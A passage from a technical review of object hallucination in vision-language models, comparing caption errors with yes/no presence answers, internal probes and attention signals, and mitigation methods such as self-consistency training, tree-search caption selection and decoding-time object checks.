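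The presence prompts also differ in their instructions, not just their tone. The two strongest levels tell the model to treat reflections and fragments as evidence and to favour "PRESENT" when unsure, so a model that reports a doubtful object may simply be following instructions. In one case, a model shown a speaker at a podium without a microphone answered "ABSENT" at the first two levels and "PRESENT" at the third, where the prompt told it to look for small or hidden microphones but not yet to favour "PRESENT". It went back to "ABSENT" at the fifth and most forceful level.

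Problems with the data weaken the result further. In an automatic check, 22 of the 100 images in which a person's actions imply a missing object did not meet the design requirements. Three of the reported averages are also inconsistent. For example, InternVL2.5's average rate is 14.4% in one place and 3.4% in another.

### Asking with the caption in view

Showing a model its earlier caption has a smaller effect than asking a question that assumes the object is there. When Wang and Lai showed LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL their earlier captions, the share of hallucinated objects that the models affirmed rose by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, from starting levels between 32% and 55%. The share for real objects changed by no more than two points. AUROC fell slightly, by 0.006 to 0.027, and the fall was statistically clear in three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

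HalluScope used different objects, so any comparison with it can only be rough. Still, LLaVA-1.5's failure rate on HalluScope was 48 points higher when the question assumed the object was present than when it asked directly. A question about the logo on a cap assumes the cap is there, whereas the text before a hallucinated object typically describes a scene in which the object would fit.

Wang and Lai's test covers only objects that the captions went on to mention. A finished caption that leaves out a traffic light might instead push the model towards answering "No". Testing this would require asking about omitted objects with and without the caption in view.

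## What happens inside the model as it writes and as it answers

The usual explanation for denied hallucinations is that the language prior gets stronger as a caption grows. After a sentence about a refrigerator and an oven, "microwave" is a likely word whether or not the kitchen has one. A question such as "Is there a microwave?" comes without this text, so the answer should depend more on the image.

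Researchers have tested this account by looking at the probabilities and vectors that a model computes as it writes. Most of the results fit it, but several fit other explanations just as well.

### Predictions with and without the image

One way to measure how much a word depends on the image is to run the model over the same caption twice, once with the image and once without it. At each step this gives two sets of probabilities for the next token:

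*p*(w) = *p*(yₜ = w | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*r*(w) = *p*(yₜ = w | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each set with their average, m = (p + r)/2, and sums over the vocabulary:

JSD = ½ Σ p(w) log₂(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ r(w) log₂(r(w)/m(w))

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no possible word in common. Suppose only two words are possible. If "clock" has a probability of 90% with the image and 10% without it, the divergence is 0.53. If it has 90% with the image and 80% without, the divergence is 0.01, because the model would probably choose "clock" from the text alone.

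Sun and colleagues measured the divergence at each step of one LLaVA-1.5 caption, for a photograph of young men playing a video game. It was low at many steps, and higher at the beginning of the caption and at the first tokens of some later sentences. Liu and colleagues, who also tested the one-word descriptions, found that the divergence dropped sharply after about the first fifth of a caption. In a random sample of 100 captions, object words after the first fifth had a much lower average divergence than those within it, and a hallucination rate about ten times higher. The first fifths probably contained only a handful of hallucinations, so the ratio is imprecise.

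Two published methods for weakening the language prior raised the divergence somewhat in the same test. With both methods, the divergence still fell after the first fifth, and the hallucination rate still rose.

A falling divergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because divergence would also fall in a perfectly accurate caption. The run without the image still includes the earlier words, which the model generated with the image. By the middle of a caption, these words already describe much of the scene. After "a kitchen with an oven, a refrigerator and a", a model without the image may well predict "sink" correctly. Low divergence means that the image made little difference to the prediction, but the word may still be correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on this comparison can penalise true descriptions that match common patterns.

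### Why hallucinations come late

The rise in errors over the course of a caption is well established. Wang and Lai divided captions from four models into thirds. Depending on the model, 3% to 8% of the objects mentioned in the first third were hallucinated, compared with 21% to 41% in the last third. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in 16,000 hand-checked InstructBLIP captions, so the rise doesn't depend on CHAIR's word matching.

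Cutting captions short also lowers the error rate. In *Curing Semantic Drift* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_I rose from 9.1% with a 64-token limit to 16.4% with a 512-token limit.

But the earlier text does not necessarily cause errors late in a caption. If the minor details near the end are harder to recognise, hallucinations would come late even in a model that did not condition on what it had already written.

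Chen and colleagues at Princeton tested whether late errors come from the length of the text or the difficulty of the objects. They asked models to describe the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" first and the prominent objects afterwards. Hallucinations then came much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions. An object's position also became a poor guide to whether it was real, even among objects that the model mentioned under both prompts. These results suggest that difficulty explains late errors better than length does. However, the effect varied between models, and asking for hard-to-see things may itself encourage guessing.

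Controlling directly for size is difficult because an absent object has no size to match. An alternative is to keep the photograph and the object the same and change only the preceding text, as the Princeton group did for objects in the fifth sentence or later. Deleting all the earlier sentences made the object words less probable on average. Replacing those sentences with filler that gave no information about the image lowered the probability by roughly half as much. Earlier text therefore makes object words more likely, and its content accounts for about half of the effect. However, these averages cover all the objects, so they don't establish that earlier text favours absent objects over real ones.

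Wang and Lai's data include a partial control for position. They replaced each photograph with a plain grey picture, ran the model over the same caption again and measured the change in its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. The states for hallucinated objects changed less than those for real ones, even among objects from the same third of a caption. So hallucinated words seem to depend less on the image, as the usual account predicts, and position alone doesn't explain the difference. How hard the object is to see might still explain it, since a small real cup could also affect the hidden state less than a large refrigerator.

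### The same object without the caption

The strongest evidence for the usual account comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that an object's probability as a one-word description separates real objects from hallucinated ones better than its probability in the caption (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.69). CLIP, tested on the object names alone, scored only 0.68, so the one-word probability reflects more than a general match between a name and a picture.

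Apart from the selection bias in this comparison, the probability of an object's name in a caption measures how likely that word is to come next, not whether the object is there. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 follows fixed patterns, such as opening with "This image features" and continuing with "In addition to". Once the model has written "Additionally, there is a", it has to name something. Suppose it gives "handbag" a probability of 30% and no other word more than 10%. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write "handbag". If someone asks whether there is a handbag, the model can answer "No", and a 30% chance would be a good reason to.

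In this example the model has the same information both times, and the earlier text hasn't weakened the image's influence. The caption just has no convenient place for "No". This would also help explain why most denials remained when Wang and Lai put the earlier caption back before the question.

Chen, He and colleagues similarly describe hallucination as a failure to select the right word. They used CLIP to score how well the recent text matched the image at each step. In their example, the match fell sharply as a hallucination began, although words that suited the image better were still among the model's top candidates. The example is suggestive, but CLIP is a crude measure for single objects, with an AUROC of 0.68 in Liu and colleagues' test.

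### Hallucinations that remain without a caption

Earlier text cannot be the immediate cause of an affirmed hallucination, because the model repeats the error when given only the image and the question. The model may have misread part of the image or inferred the object from the rest of the scene.

Even so, the hidden states contain some sign of these errors. A common way to look for such signs is a linear probe, which turns a hidden state h into a single score:

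score = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on objects known to be real or hallucinated, then test the probe on other objects. If the probe can tell which of these are real and which are hallucinated, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes them, though the model may not use that information.

Wang and Lai's probes worked best in the middle layers of all four models. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO, the AUROC was 0.90 at layer 4, 0.93 at layer 20 and 0.91 at the last layer, 36. The layer 4 figure is surprisingly high, since the hidden states there mainly group objects by category. A probe could do fairly well at that layer by learning which categories the model often hallucinates, without any information about whether a particular photograph contains the object.

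They also trained a probe without labels. It learned from rough guesses based on four signals:

- how little the hidden state changed with a grey image
- how unusual the hidden state was
- how far the model's state had moved away from the image since the start of the caption
- how uncertain the model was about the next word

When Wang and Lai ranked all the objects for each model by this probe's score, the riskiest 35% included 68% to 82% of the hallucinated objects that the model affirmed and 17% to 29% of the real ones it affirmed. Among LLaVA-1.5's COCO objects with similar values of P(yes), adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.50–0.77 to 0.65–0.86. The hidden states therefore contain information about hallucinations that the yes/no answer does not.

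Adding the probe brought only a small practical gain. With the number of rejected objects held constant, it caught 22 more hallucinations on COCO, across four models and 1,000 photographs (95% interval 6 to 39). On AMBER it caught eight more, which could be chance. Many affirmed hallucinations evidently look like real objects by both measures.

Position may also account for part of the probe's success. For LLaVA-1.5, the signal for movement away from the image distinguished real from hallucinated objects only when Wang and Lai pooled all positions, and hardly did so within the same fifth of a caption. A probe that learns from this signal will tend to rate later objects as riskier, and later objects are hallucinated more often.

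### Misread patches and expected objects

Other experiments trace hallucinations back to parts of the image. When a layer updates a token's hidden state, it mixes in information from earlier positions, which include image patches and words. The weights it gives those positions, called attention, add up to 1, so researchers can calculate what share goes to the image.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 COCO photographs, it attended to the image about as strongly when naming hallucinated objects as when naming real ones. This was in layers 20 to 27 of 32, where attention to the image peaked as the model wrote an object word. In those layers, the result contradicts the common explanation that models hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image. The paper's supplement reports the same result for three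 more models.

They then used a technique called the logit lens to see what the most attended patches represented. Normally, only the last hidden state passes through the output matrix W, which converts it into probabilities for words. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer *l*, in this case that of an image patch:

*p*ₗₑₙₛ = softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾)

When the model mentioned a suitcase that was in the image, the patches it attended to produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground, which did not produce "phone" or anything close to it.

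To find out whether these patches caused the hallucinations, Wang, Yang and colleagues covered them up and had the model describe the altered photograph. They used the result to sort hallucinations into two types, which occurred in LLaVA-1.5 at a ratio of about two to one:

| Type | After covering the patches | Example | What the logit lens produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual uncertainty | The object disappears from the caption | A handbag, with attention on folds of clothing or shadows | "bottle" |
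| Contextual prior | The object remains, and attention moves to other patches | A microwave in a kitchen | "vent" |

If the ratio is right, most of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations depend on particular parts of the image, which an account based only on earlier text doesn't explain. Similarly, *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens largely prevents hallucinations across several models and datasets. In LLaVA-1.5, that would be about nine of the 576 patches.

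The two-to-one ratio may exaggerate visual uncertainty, because the model writes a whole new caption after the change and may leave out an object for other reasons. In one example, covering the patches removed both a hallucinated bicycle and a parked car from the caption. The original caption had introduced the bicycle with "Additionally, there is a", and the new, shorter caption had no such sentence. Covering random patches would show how often objects disappear anyway.

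The contextual type is also ambiguous. When the microwave stayed in the caption, the rest of the kitchen was still visible, so the model could have inferred it from the scene as easily as from the words it had already written. The difference matters for presence questions because the model answers them with the whole scene but without the caption.

The Princeton group's test isolates the text better. They kept the caption, replaced the entire photograph with a blank grey picture and checked whether the model still predicted the hallucinated word at the same point. If it did, they classed the hallucination as based on language. If the prediction changed, the image must have played some part, perhaps together with the text. But this test has the opposite weakness. The caption already describes a kitchen, so the text may be enough to predict a microwave even if the scene originally suggested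 it.

The masking experiment included no presence questions, so it cannot confirm the natural expectation that models deny contextual hallucinations when asked about them and affirm visual ones. The study of captions and stories gives some reason to doubt it. GPT-4o rated the hallucinations that models affirmed as better suited to the scene than those they denied, whereas contextual hallucinations should suit the scene best.

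### Signals that mostly follow position

An internal signal can identify hallucinations without revealing anything about what the model perceives. Sun and colleagues trained a small network to label each token of LLaVA-1.5's captions as accurate or inaccurate from its hidden state. They compared versions that used the hidden state from a run with the image, the hidden state from a run without it, and the difference between the two. The F1 score for inaccurate tokens was 66.1 with the image, only slightly higher than the 63.8 without it, and 71.7 with the difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the version without the image had learned where in a caption errors tend to occur. It could also have learned which objects and phrases tend to be wrong, since that run still included the text.

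The Princeton group tested seven published signals on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs, with the position of the word as a baseline. They then applied their deletion and filler tests. A score that fell when they deleted the earlier sentences, but not when they replaced them with filler, was responding to position. The last column of the table gives the share of the fall that they attribute to position.

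| Signal | AUROC, average of six models | Fall due to position, LLaVA-1.5-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the word | 0.80 | – |
| Attention to the image | 0.81 | 93 |
| Attention to earlier caption text | 0.81 | 98 |
| Similarity to image patches and the end of the prompt | 0.80 | 67 |
| Object's probability under the logit lens | 0.76 | no fall |
| Similarity to image patches | 0.73 | 20 |
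| Probability of the word in the caption | 0.70 | moves the other way |

The attention-based signals do barely better than position, and they respond to almost nothing else about the earlier text. This may be partly because attention adds up to 1, so each new word in the caption takes a share that could have gone to the image.

This also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. The image-attention signal in the table comes from layers 5 to 18, where earlier work found that real objects receive more attention than hallucinated ones, but Wang, Yang and colleagues found no difference in layers 20 to 27. Much of the difference in layers 5 to 18 may arise because real objects tend to be mentioned sooner.

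The Princeton group got a similar result when it replaced the photograph with a blank picture but kept the caption and the labels. A signal that depends on the image should then drop to chance. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the logit lens and the word probability did, while the two attention signals hardly changed. The attention signals fell to near chance when the model described small objects first. Results for some of the other models were less clear, and a few signals depended on both position and the image.

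The logit lens does better in these tests than its average AUROC suggests, because it uses only the image patches and doesn't respond to the earlier text. This somewhat supports Wang, Yang and colleagues' reading of the patches. But the logit lens's accuracy varies between models, from 0.88 for InstructBLIP to 0.69 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The internal signals were clearly better than the word probabilities at detecting hallucinations that persisted with the blank picture, but not those that depended on the image. When the Princeton group combined all seven signals with position, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-13B rose to 0.89, from 0.83 for position alone. In Wang and Lai's tests, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 0.90 from its answer to a single presence question. The comparison is only approximate because the models and object counts differ, but asking the question seems to detect hallucinations about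 as well as combining all of these signals.

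## Making captions follow the yes/no answer

If a model's yes/no answers contain information that its captions don't use, using those answers should improve the captions. Chen and colleagues reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions by deleting objects for which the model answered "no" when asked if they were present, but they tested this only on objects already known to be absent. A practical method has to ask about every object and may also remove objects that are present. Researchers have since used yes/no checks to retrain models, interrupt caption generation and correct finished captions.

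### Training on the model's own denials

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* uses a model's own "No" answers to build training data. It took 50,000 COCO photographs without labels and had LLaVA-1.5 write three detailed captions for each. A program picked out the objects in every caption, and the model answered a yes/no question about whether each one was in the photograph. When two captions of the same photograph drew different numbers of "No" answers, the one with fewer became the preferred caption and the other the rejected one. This produced 26,720 pairs.

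They then trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that minimises the average of

L = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(y⁺) ÷ *p*₀(y⁺)) − log(*p*(y⁻) ÷ *p*₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred caption and y⁻ is the rejected one, *p* is a caption's probability under the model being trained, and *p*₀ is its probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. L falls when training raises the preferred caption's probability by a larger factor than the rejected caption's.

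A second set of 19,844 pairs came from open-ended questions about images. The model described the image and then answered the question, and GPT-4 turned the statements about attributes and relations into yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5 still answered these yes/no questions itself, and its answers were used to rank the replies.

The headline results on AMBER are that the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while F1 on all yes/no questions rose from 74.7 to 85.2. The starting figures are the ones that AMBER published for LLaVA-1.5. In the paper's own run, the original model did somewhat better, so the improvement is smaller but still large:

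| Pairs used in training | Captions with a hallucination (%) | CHAIR (%) | F1, all yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 6.5 | 77.7 |
| Captions | 12.5 | 2.5 | 83.3 |
| Replies to open-ended questions | 33.6 | 7.3 | 79.9 |
| Both | 10.3 | 2.0 | 85.2 |

Training lowered CHAIR from 6.5% to 2.0%, which is more than the model's denials alone would explain. In Wang and Lai's tests, LLaVA-1.5 denied 58% of its hallucinated objects on AMBER. By the earlier formula for deletions, removing 58% of hallucinated objects would lower CHAIR only to about 2.8%. The retrained model therefore seems to have dropped some hallucinations that it would have affirmed. It may have learned a more general habit, such as leaving out the minor details where most errors occur.

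Ranking captions this way encourages the model to mention fewer objects, because each extra object is another chance of a "No". In one variant, the preferred caption had to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. The model's captions then covered 57.8% of the labelled objects, up from about 51%, but 25.9% of the captions contained a hallucination. So the fall to 10.3% may depend partly on a preference for captions with fewer claims. The variant also had 53% fewer training pairs, which could have weakened its effect.

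The method helped a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much less. After the same kind of training, the share of its AMBER captions containing a hallucination fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%, although its CHAIR score improved from 6.3% to 5.0%.

### Searching for better sentences

Chen and colleagues' pilot experiment, in which LLaVA-1.5 got worse at both tasks after training on a stronger model's captions, led them to use captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself. They compared three sources of training captions on AMBER, with 10,000 captions from each:

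| Source of the training captions | CHAIR (%) | Captions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, selected by the method below | 4.5 | 15.4 |

Training on Qwen3-VL's captions doubled the share of faulty captions but raised CHAIR by only a fifth. Length probably explains part of this, since Qwen3-VL writes long captions and a model that imitates them has more chances to make a mistake. Training on LLaVA-1.5's own unselected captions changed almost nothing, so most of the improvement in the last row must come from the selection.

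Their method, called OSCAR, selects captions with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The search builds a caption one sentence at a time. At each point the model proposes several possible next sentences, and each gets two scores:

- **Self-check.** The model reads the sentence and answers whether it mentions any object that is not in the image. The score is the probability of "No".
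- **Outcome.** The model completes the caption from that point, and a program compares all its objects with COCO's labels. If even one is absent, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is a rating of the caption's consistency, fluency and lack of repetition.

The search adds the two scores and passes the result back to the earlier sentences. This lowers the value of a sentence that is accurate but tends to lead to later hallucinations. Chen and colleagues then pair the best captions with the worst, and the best sentences with the worst alternatives at the same point. They train the model on these pairs with DPO and repeat the process with the retrained model.

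Because the outcome score uses COCO's labels, the improvement doesn't come purely from what the model already knows. One round of training with different parts of the method gave these results:

| How the method selected captions | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 | 14.3 | 85.87 |
| Self-check, no tree search | 46.7 | 13.8 | 86.01 |
| Self-check with tree search | 45.6 | 13.5 | 86.00 |
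| Outcome score with tree search | 44.0 | 12.6 | 86.03 |
| Both scores with tree search | 32.0 | 9.7 | 86.04 |

With the self-check as its only score, the search lowered CHAIR_S by 3.4 points. Adding the outcome score lowered it by another 13.6. But CHAIR_S was 12 points higher without the self-check, probably because the self-check scores each sentence separately, while the labels reject a whole caption without identifying the faulty sentence.

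The self-check achieved surprisingly little alone, given that deleting denied objects lowered CHAIR_S by 13 points. The deletion test had the advantage of labels, but its question was also easier because it covered one object, whereas the self-check covers everything in a sentence at once. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* asked about one object at a time and got a much larger improvement from training, though on a different benchmark.

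### Checking each object as the model writes it

Retraining changes a model in ways that are hard to trace back to particular answers. Wang and Lai leave the model as it is and act on its answers while it writes. Their program, CLOSE, works as follows:

1. When the model names a new kind of object, the program asks it separately whether that object is in the image, without showing it the caption.
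2. The program combines P(yes) with a score *s* based on the model's hidden states, which it learned without labels.
3. If the combined risk is high compared with that of objects in earlier images, the program refuses the object.
4. It deletes the caption back to the refused word, bans all the listed spellings of that object and lets the model continue. If the model keeps proposing refused objects in the same sentence, the program goes back further and eventually ends or deletes the sentence.

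The risk of an object is

risk = 0.7 × R(1 − P(yes)) + 0.3 × R(*s*)

where R is the rank of a value among those from earlier images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user chooses what share of mentions to refuse. Wang and Lai use ranks because models differ greatly in their confidence. To refuse 35% of mentions from P(yes) alone, the cut-off would have to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

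LLaVA-1.5's original captions of 500 COCO photographs mentioned 1,232 real objects and 431 hallucinated ones. The table gives the results of different checks and refusal rates. An object counts as lost if it was in the original caption but not in the new one.

| Check | Mentions refused (%) | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects lost | CHAIR_S (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 431 | 0 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
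| P(yes) only | 20 | 210 | 76 | 30.6 | 76.4 |
| Hidden states only | 20 | 223 | 90 | 35.0 | 74.8 |
| Both | 20 | 183 | 50 | 29.2 | 77.8 |
| Both | 30 | 92 | 144 | 16.2 | 71.7 |
| Both | 40 | 35 | 276 | 6.6 | 63.0 |
| P(yes) only | 50 | 23 | 425 | 4.4 | 53.3 |
| Both | 50 | 19 | 412 | 3.6 | 53.7 |

With P(yes) alone, the number of hallucinated objects fell by 51%, while only 6% of the real ones disappeared. Refusing 20% of mentions at random would remove about the same share of both. The captions became only about 3% shorter, so their length doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the yes/no answers contain information the captions had not used.

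The hidden-state check asked the model no question, but it removed nearly as many hallucinations as P(yes) did, along with slightly more real objects. Some of the missing information was therefore already in the model's hidden state when it wrote the word.

As the refusal rate rises, the method removes fewer hallucinated objects for each real one it loses. At a refusal rate of 20%, the full method removed 248 hallucinated objects and lost 50 real ones. Going from 20% to 50% removed another 164 hallucinated objects but lost another 362 real ones. At 50%, the caption no longer follows the model's yes/no answers. Refusing 35% of mentions using P(yes) alone already requires a cut-off of 0.75, so refusing half of them means rejecting many objects the model would say are present.

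Qwen3-VL's captions improved with a smaller loss of real objects. Excluding the simplest miscounts, such as the colour "orange" counted as an object, the captions contained 313 hallucinated objects. Refusing 20% of object mentions reduced this to 67, but also removed 47 of the 1,212 real objects. Using P(yes) alone to choose which mentions to refuse left 84 hallucinated objects.

### Refused objects that come back

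When a model is blocked from writing a word, it often writes something close to it. In one kitchen caption, after CLOSE blocked "bowl", LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bowel" and later "bowels". CLOSE therefore uses a table of misspellings, synonyms and related words to recognise blocked objects. On 400 development captions, this reduced the number that mentioned a blocked object again from 49 to 5.

The table can't stop the model from inventing a different object. Qwen3-VL described a small black appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". CLOSE blocked "toaster", then "oven", then "microwave", and the model then wrote "blender". The photograph has neither a coffee maker nor a blender, but both words were outside the official vocabulary, so CLOSE did not check them and CHAIR did not count them.

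Wang and Lai measured this effect in Qwen3-VL's captions of 500 AMBER photographs, using Claude Opus 5.5 to judge every noun:

| Objects that CLOSE checked | Hallucinations in the official vocabulary | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 |
| Official vocabulary | 0 | 210 |
| Much larger vocabulary | 9 in total, both kinds together | |

The captions no longer hallucinated any objects in the official vocabulary, but hallucinations across all nouns fell by only a third, from 312 to 210. Using the larger vocabulary nearly eliminated hallucinations, but the captions also lost 24% of their real objects. The COCO figures probably overstate the improvement in a similar way.

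The blender example also fits the idea that a caption has no convenient place for "No". The sentence needs another noun after "a coffee maker or", and banning one noun only makes the next candidate more likely. Deleting the whole phrase would solve this, but CLOSE does so only after repeated refusals.

### Correcting finished captions

Other methods check the objects after the model has written its captions. Liu and colleagues use their one-word description test instead of a yes/no question. In one version, LLaVA-1.5 writes ten captions, and a program keeps the one whose objects have the highest average probability as one-word descriptions. CHAIR_S fell from 50.0% to 28.8%, but recall also fell, from about 77% to 70%. In the other version, the program takes three captions, deletes sentences that contain a low-probability object, and has the model merge the rest. This lowered CHAIR_S to 22.8%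 and recall to about 67%, although the merged captions were slightly longer than the originals.

The results depend on the quality of the check. When Liu and colleagues replaced the one-word test with CLIP's measure of how well the object's name matches the picture, hallucinations fell less and the captions kept fewer real objects.

*R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) has the model recheck the places where it says objects are. The model gives coordinates for each object in its caption, and a program draws a box there. The model then describes the boxed region seven times, and if none of the descriptions mentions the object, GPT-3.5 removes it from the caption. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave someone's hand as the location of a nonexistent handbag, and its descriptions of that region didn't mention a handbag.

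With this method, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 52.0% to 30.0%, and its captions' F1 score rose from 73.2 to 77.5. Every CHAIR_S figure in the paper is a multiple of 2%, so the test may have used only 50 photographs.

Neither method asks a yes/no question, yet both reduce hallucinations about as much as using P(yes) to refuse 20% of mentions. The comparison is rough because the starting captions and settings differ, but it suggests that checking the image again helps, whether or not the check is a yes/no question.

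### Listing the objects first

The object lists that Kaul and colleagues added to LLaVA's training make the model identify which objects are present before it describes the image. In the training lists, each present object has one of nine positions, such as "bottom left", and the absent objects are mainly ones that often appear with those in the image.

The list resembles self-asking done in advance, except that human labels taught the model how to fill it in. For LLaVA-1.5, the results were as follows, with the caption figures averaged over categories:

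| LLaVA-1.5 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 69.9 → 86.1 | 56.4 → 77.0 |
| Answers to POPE | 81.9 → 89.8 | 90.8 → 83.7 |

Precision rose in both tasks but recall rose only in the captions, which is why the caption score improved by 17 points and the F1 for answers by less than one. A list probably helps a caption both by ruling out absent objects and by bringing up real ones that the model would otherwise leave out. A presence question already names its object, so a list can't help by bringing it up.

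The large rise in caption recall is unusual among these methods. Part of it may come from the labels, because the training lists and the test both used COCO's 80 categories. A model that has learned which objects COCO's annotators mark will mention more of them, even if it is no better at recognizing objects.

### What the captions lose

AMBER allows a rough comparison of the methods' drawbacks, since several groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on it. The table also includes a method that doesn't rely on the model's existing answers. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) trained the model to mark its own phrases as reliable or unreliable, using 1.3 million samples, many with deliberately false phrases. When the probability of an "unreliable" mark passes a threshold, the model goes back and tries again.

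| Method | Captions with a hallucination (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* | 29.4 → 10.3 | 51.4 → 50.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, three rounds | 31.2 → 17.2 | 49.6 → 45.7 |
| Wang and Lai, 20% refused | 36.0 → 9.6 | 51.7 → 50.3 |
| Wang and Lai, 50% refused | 36.0 → 1.8 | 51.7 → 35.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, default threshold | 36.4 → 30.4 | 51.0 → 52.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, strict threshold | 36.4 → 10.2 | 51.0 → 26.9 |

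Three of the methods reach a hallucination rate of about 10%. The two that use the model's own yes/no answers lose almost no coverage, while Wu and colleagues' captions lose nearly half of theirs. The methods also replace rejected text differently, so the source of the signal may not be the only reason for the difference in coverage. Still, the result is evidence that the answers don't help merely by making the model describe less.

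Going much below 10% means losing many real objects, even with the yes/no answers. The model answers "yes" for most of the hallucinated objects that remain, and removing them also removes real objects with equally uncertain answers.

### Do better captions bring better answers?

CLOSE acts only when the model names an object, so it can't improve plain "Yes" or "No" answers, and its POPE results are identical to the original model's. Training could help both tasks, and it appears to in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, where training with only caption pairs as targets raised F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 77.7 to 83.3.

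Much of the improvement in answers, however, could come from a greater readiness to say "No". AMBER's presence questions, where "No" is always right, account for about 7 of the 8.4 points by which overall accuracy rose after the full training. The other questions include true claims, which makes it possible to calculate how often the model wrongly denies them. Let n be the share of questions whose correct answer is "No", R the share of those that the model gets right, and g the share of true claims it denies. Then

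accuracy = Rn + (1 − g)(1 − n)

precision = Rn ÷ (Rn + g(1 − n))

The paper gives accuracy, precision and R, so we can solve these two equations for n and g. For each type of question, n is the same before and after training, as it should be.

| LLaVA-1.5's answers on AMBER | False claims denied (%) | True claims denied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 71.5 → 91.7 | no such questions |
| Attributes | 51.0 → 76.5 | 7 → 24 |
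| Relations | 60.2 → 86.8 | 16 → 51 |

After training, the model denied half of the true relations it was asked about. Its accuracy on relations fell from 73.9% to 64.5%, even though F1 rose slightly. Its answers about whether objects are present may also have shifted toward "no", but AMBER can't show this because it has no questions about present objects. Such a shift probably doesn't fully explain the results, since accuracy on attributes rose from 72.0% to 76.5%. Accuracy at naming the categories of several objects at once also rose, from 13.9% to 23.5% on mixed sets of objects.

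Half of the objects POPE asks about are present, which makes it a better test. Three rounds of Chen and colleagues' training cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 49.0% to 27.6%, but raised its POPE F1 only from 85.9 to 86.2. The same model's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 75.5 to 80.2. The 13-billion-parameter version's CHAIR_S fell from 44.8% to 5.4%, and its POPE F1 rose by 0.6.

One reason to expect such a gap is that training on captions ranked by a model's own answers can bring the captions closer to those answers, but it provides no information about which answers are wrong. COCO's labels could have helped identify wrong answers, but Chen and colleagues used them only to score captions.

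Better yes/no answers don't guarantee better captions. When *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* used only the pairs from open-ended questions, F1 on the yes/no questions rose by 2.2 points, but the share of captions with a hallucination also rose, from 29.4% to 33.6%.

The largest improvement on POPE came from using descriptions to correct answers. When Xie and colleagues applied their region check to LLaVA-1.5's replies, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 91.6%, or to 89.9% without GPT-3.5. The model had wrongly answered "Yes" about some objects that it didn't mention when describing the region where they supposedly were.

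## Which answer shows what the model perceives?

Suppose a model mentions a clock in its caption but answers "no" when asked whether there is one. Which answer shows what the model perceives depends partly on what "perceives" means. Perceiving clocks could mean that the vectors from the model's image encoder differ in some regular way between photographs with a clock and similar photographs without one. It could also mean that those differences affect the language model's output under at least one kind of request. Or it could mean only that the model's answer says there is a clock.

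The information an image encoder captures can differ from the information the language model uses. The encoder may capture a small clock in the image, but the language model may be unable to use that information, or may use it when answering a question but not when writing a caption. Since the answer and the caption start from the same image vectors, a disagreement between them is not evidence that the encoding is poor.

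A single correct "No" could be a guess, so only a pattern of correct answers is evidence that the model has usable information about the image. If a model says "No" much more often for photographs without clocks than for photographs with them, information from the image must be affecting its answers.

Most of the debate is about what information the model can use. Some researchers treat the yes/no answer as the better guide to this, though there is also a case for the caption. The model may instead base both replies on the same evidence but apply different thresholds, or it may have no single belief for either reply to express.

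### The case for the yes/no answer

Li and colleagues, who built POPE, asked whether models' answers to it "genuinely reflect their perception of objects" and concluded that they do. Chen and colleagues make the best argument for this view. They hold that naming the object in a question reduces the influence of the language prior, and they infer that models underuse a "latent capacity for self-verification" when writing.

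The two papers reach this view from opposite findings. Li and colleagues trusted the answers because they agreed with the captions, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the answers were right where the captions were wrong. Neither finding is enough alone, because an answer and a caption can share an error, and Chen and colleagues asked only about absent objects.

If a model's answers show what it perceives, it should deny absent objects far more often than real ones and rarely affirm objects it invented. The first prediction holds, since every model Long and colleagues tested was at least seven times as likely to deny a hallucinated object as a real one. But the second fails, because LLaVA-1.5 affirmed at least a third of its hallucinated objects however researchers worded the question.

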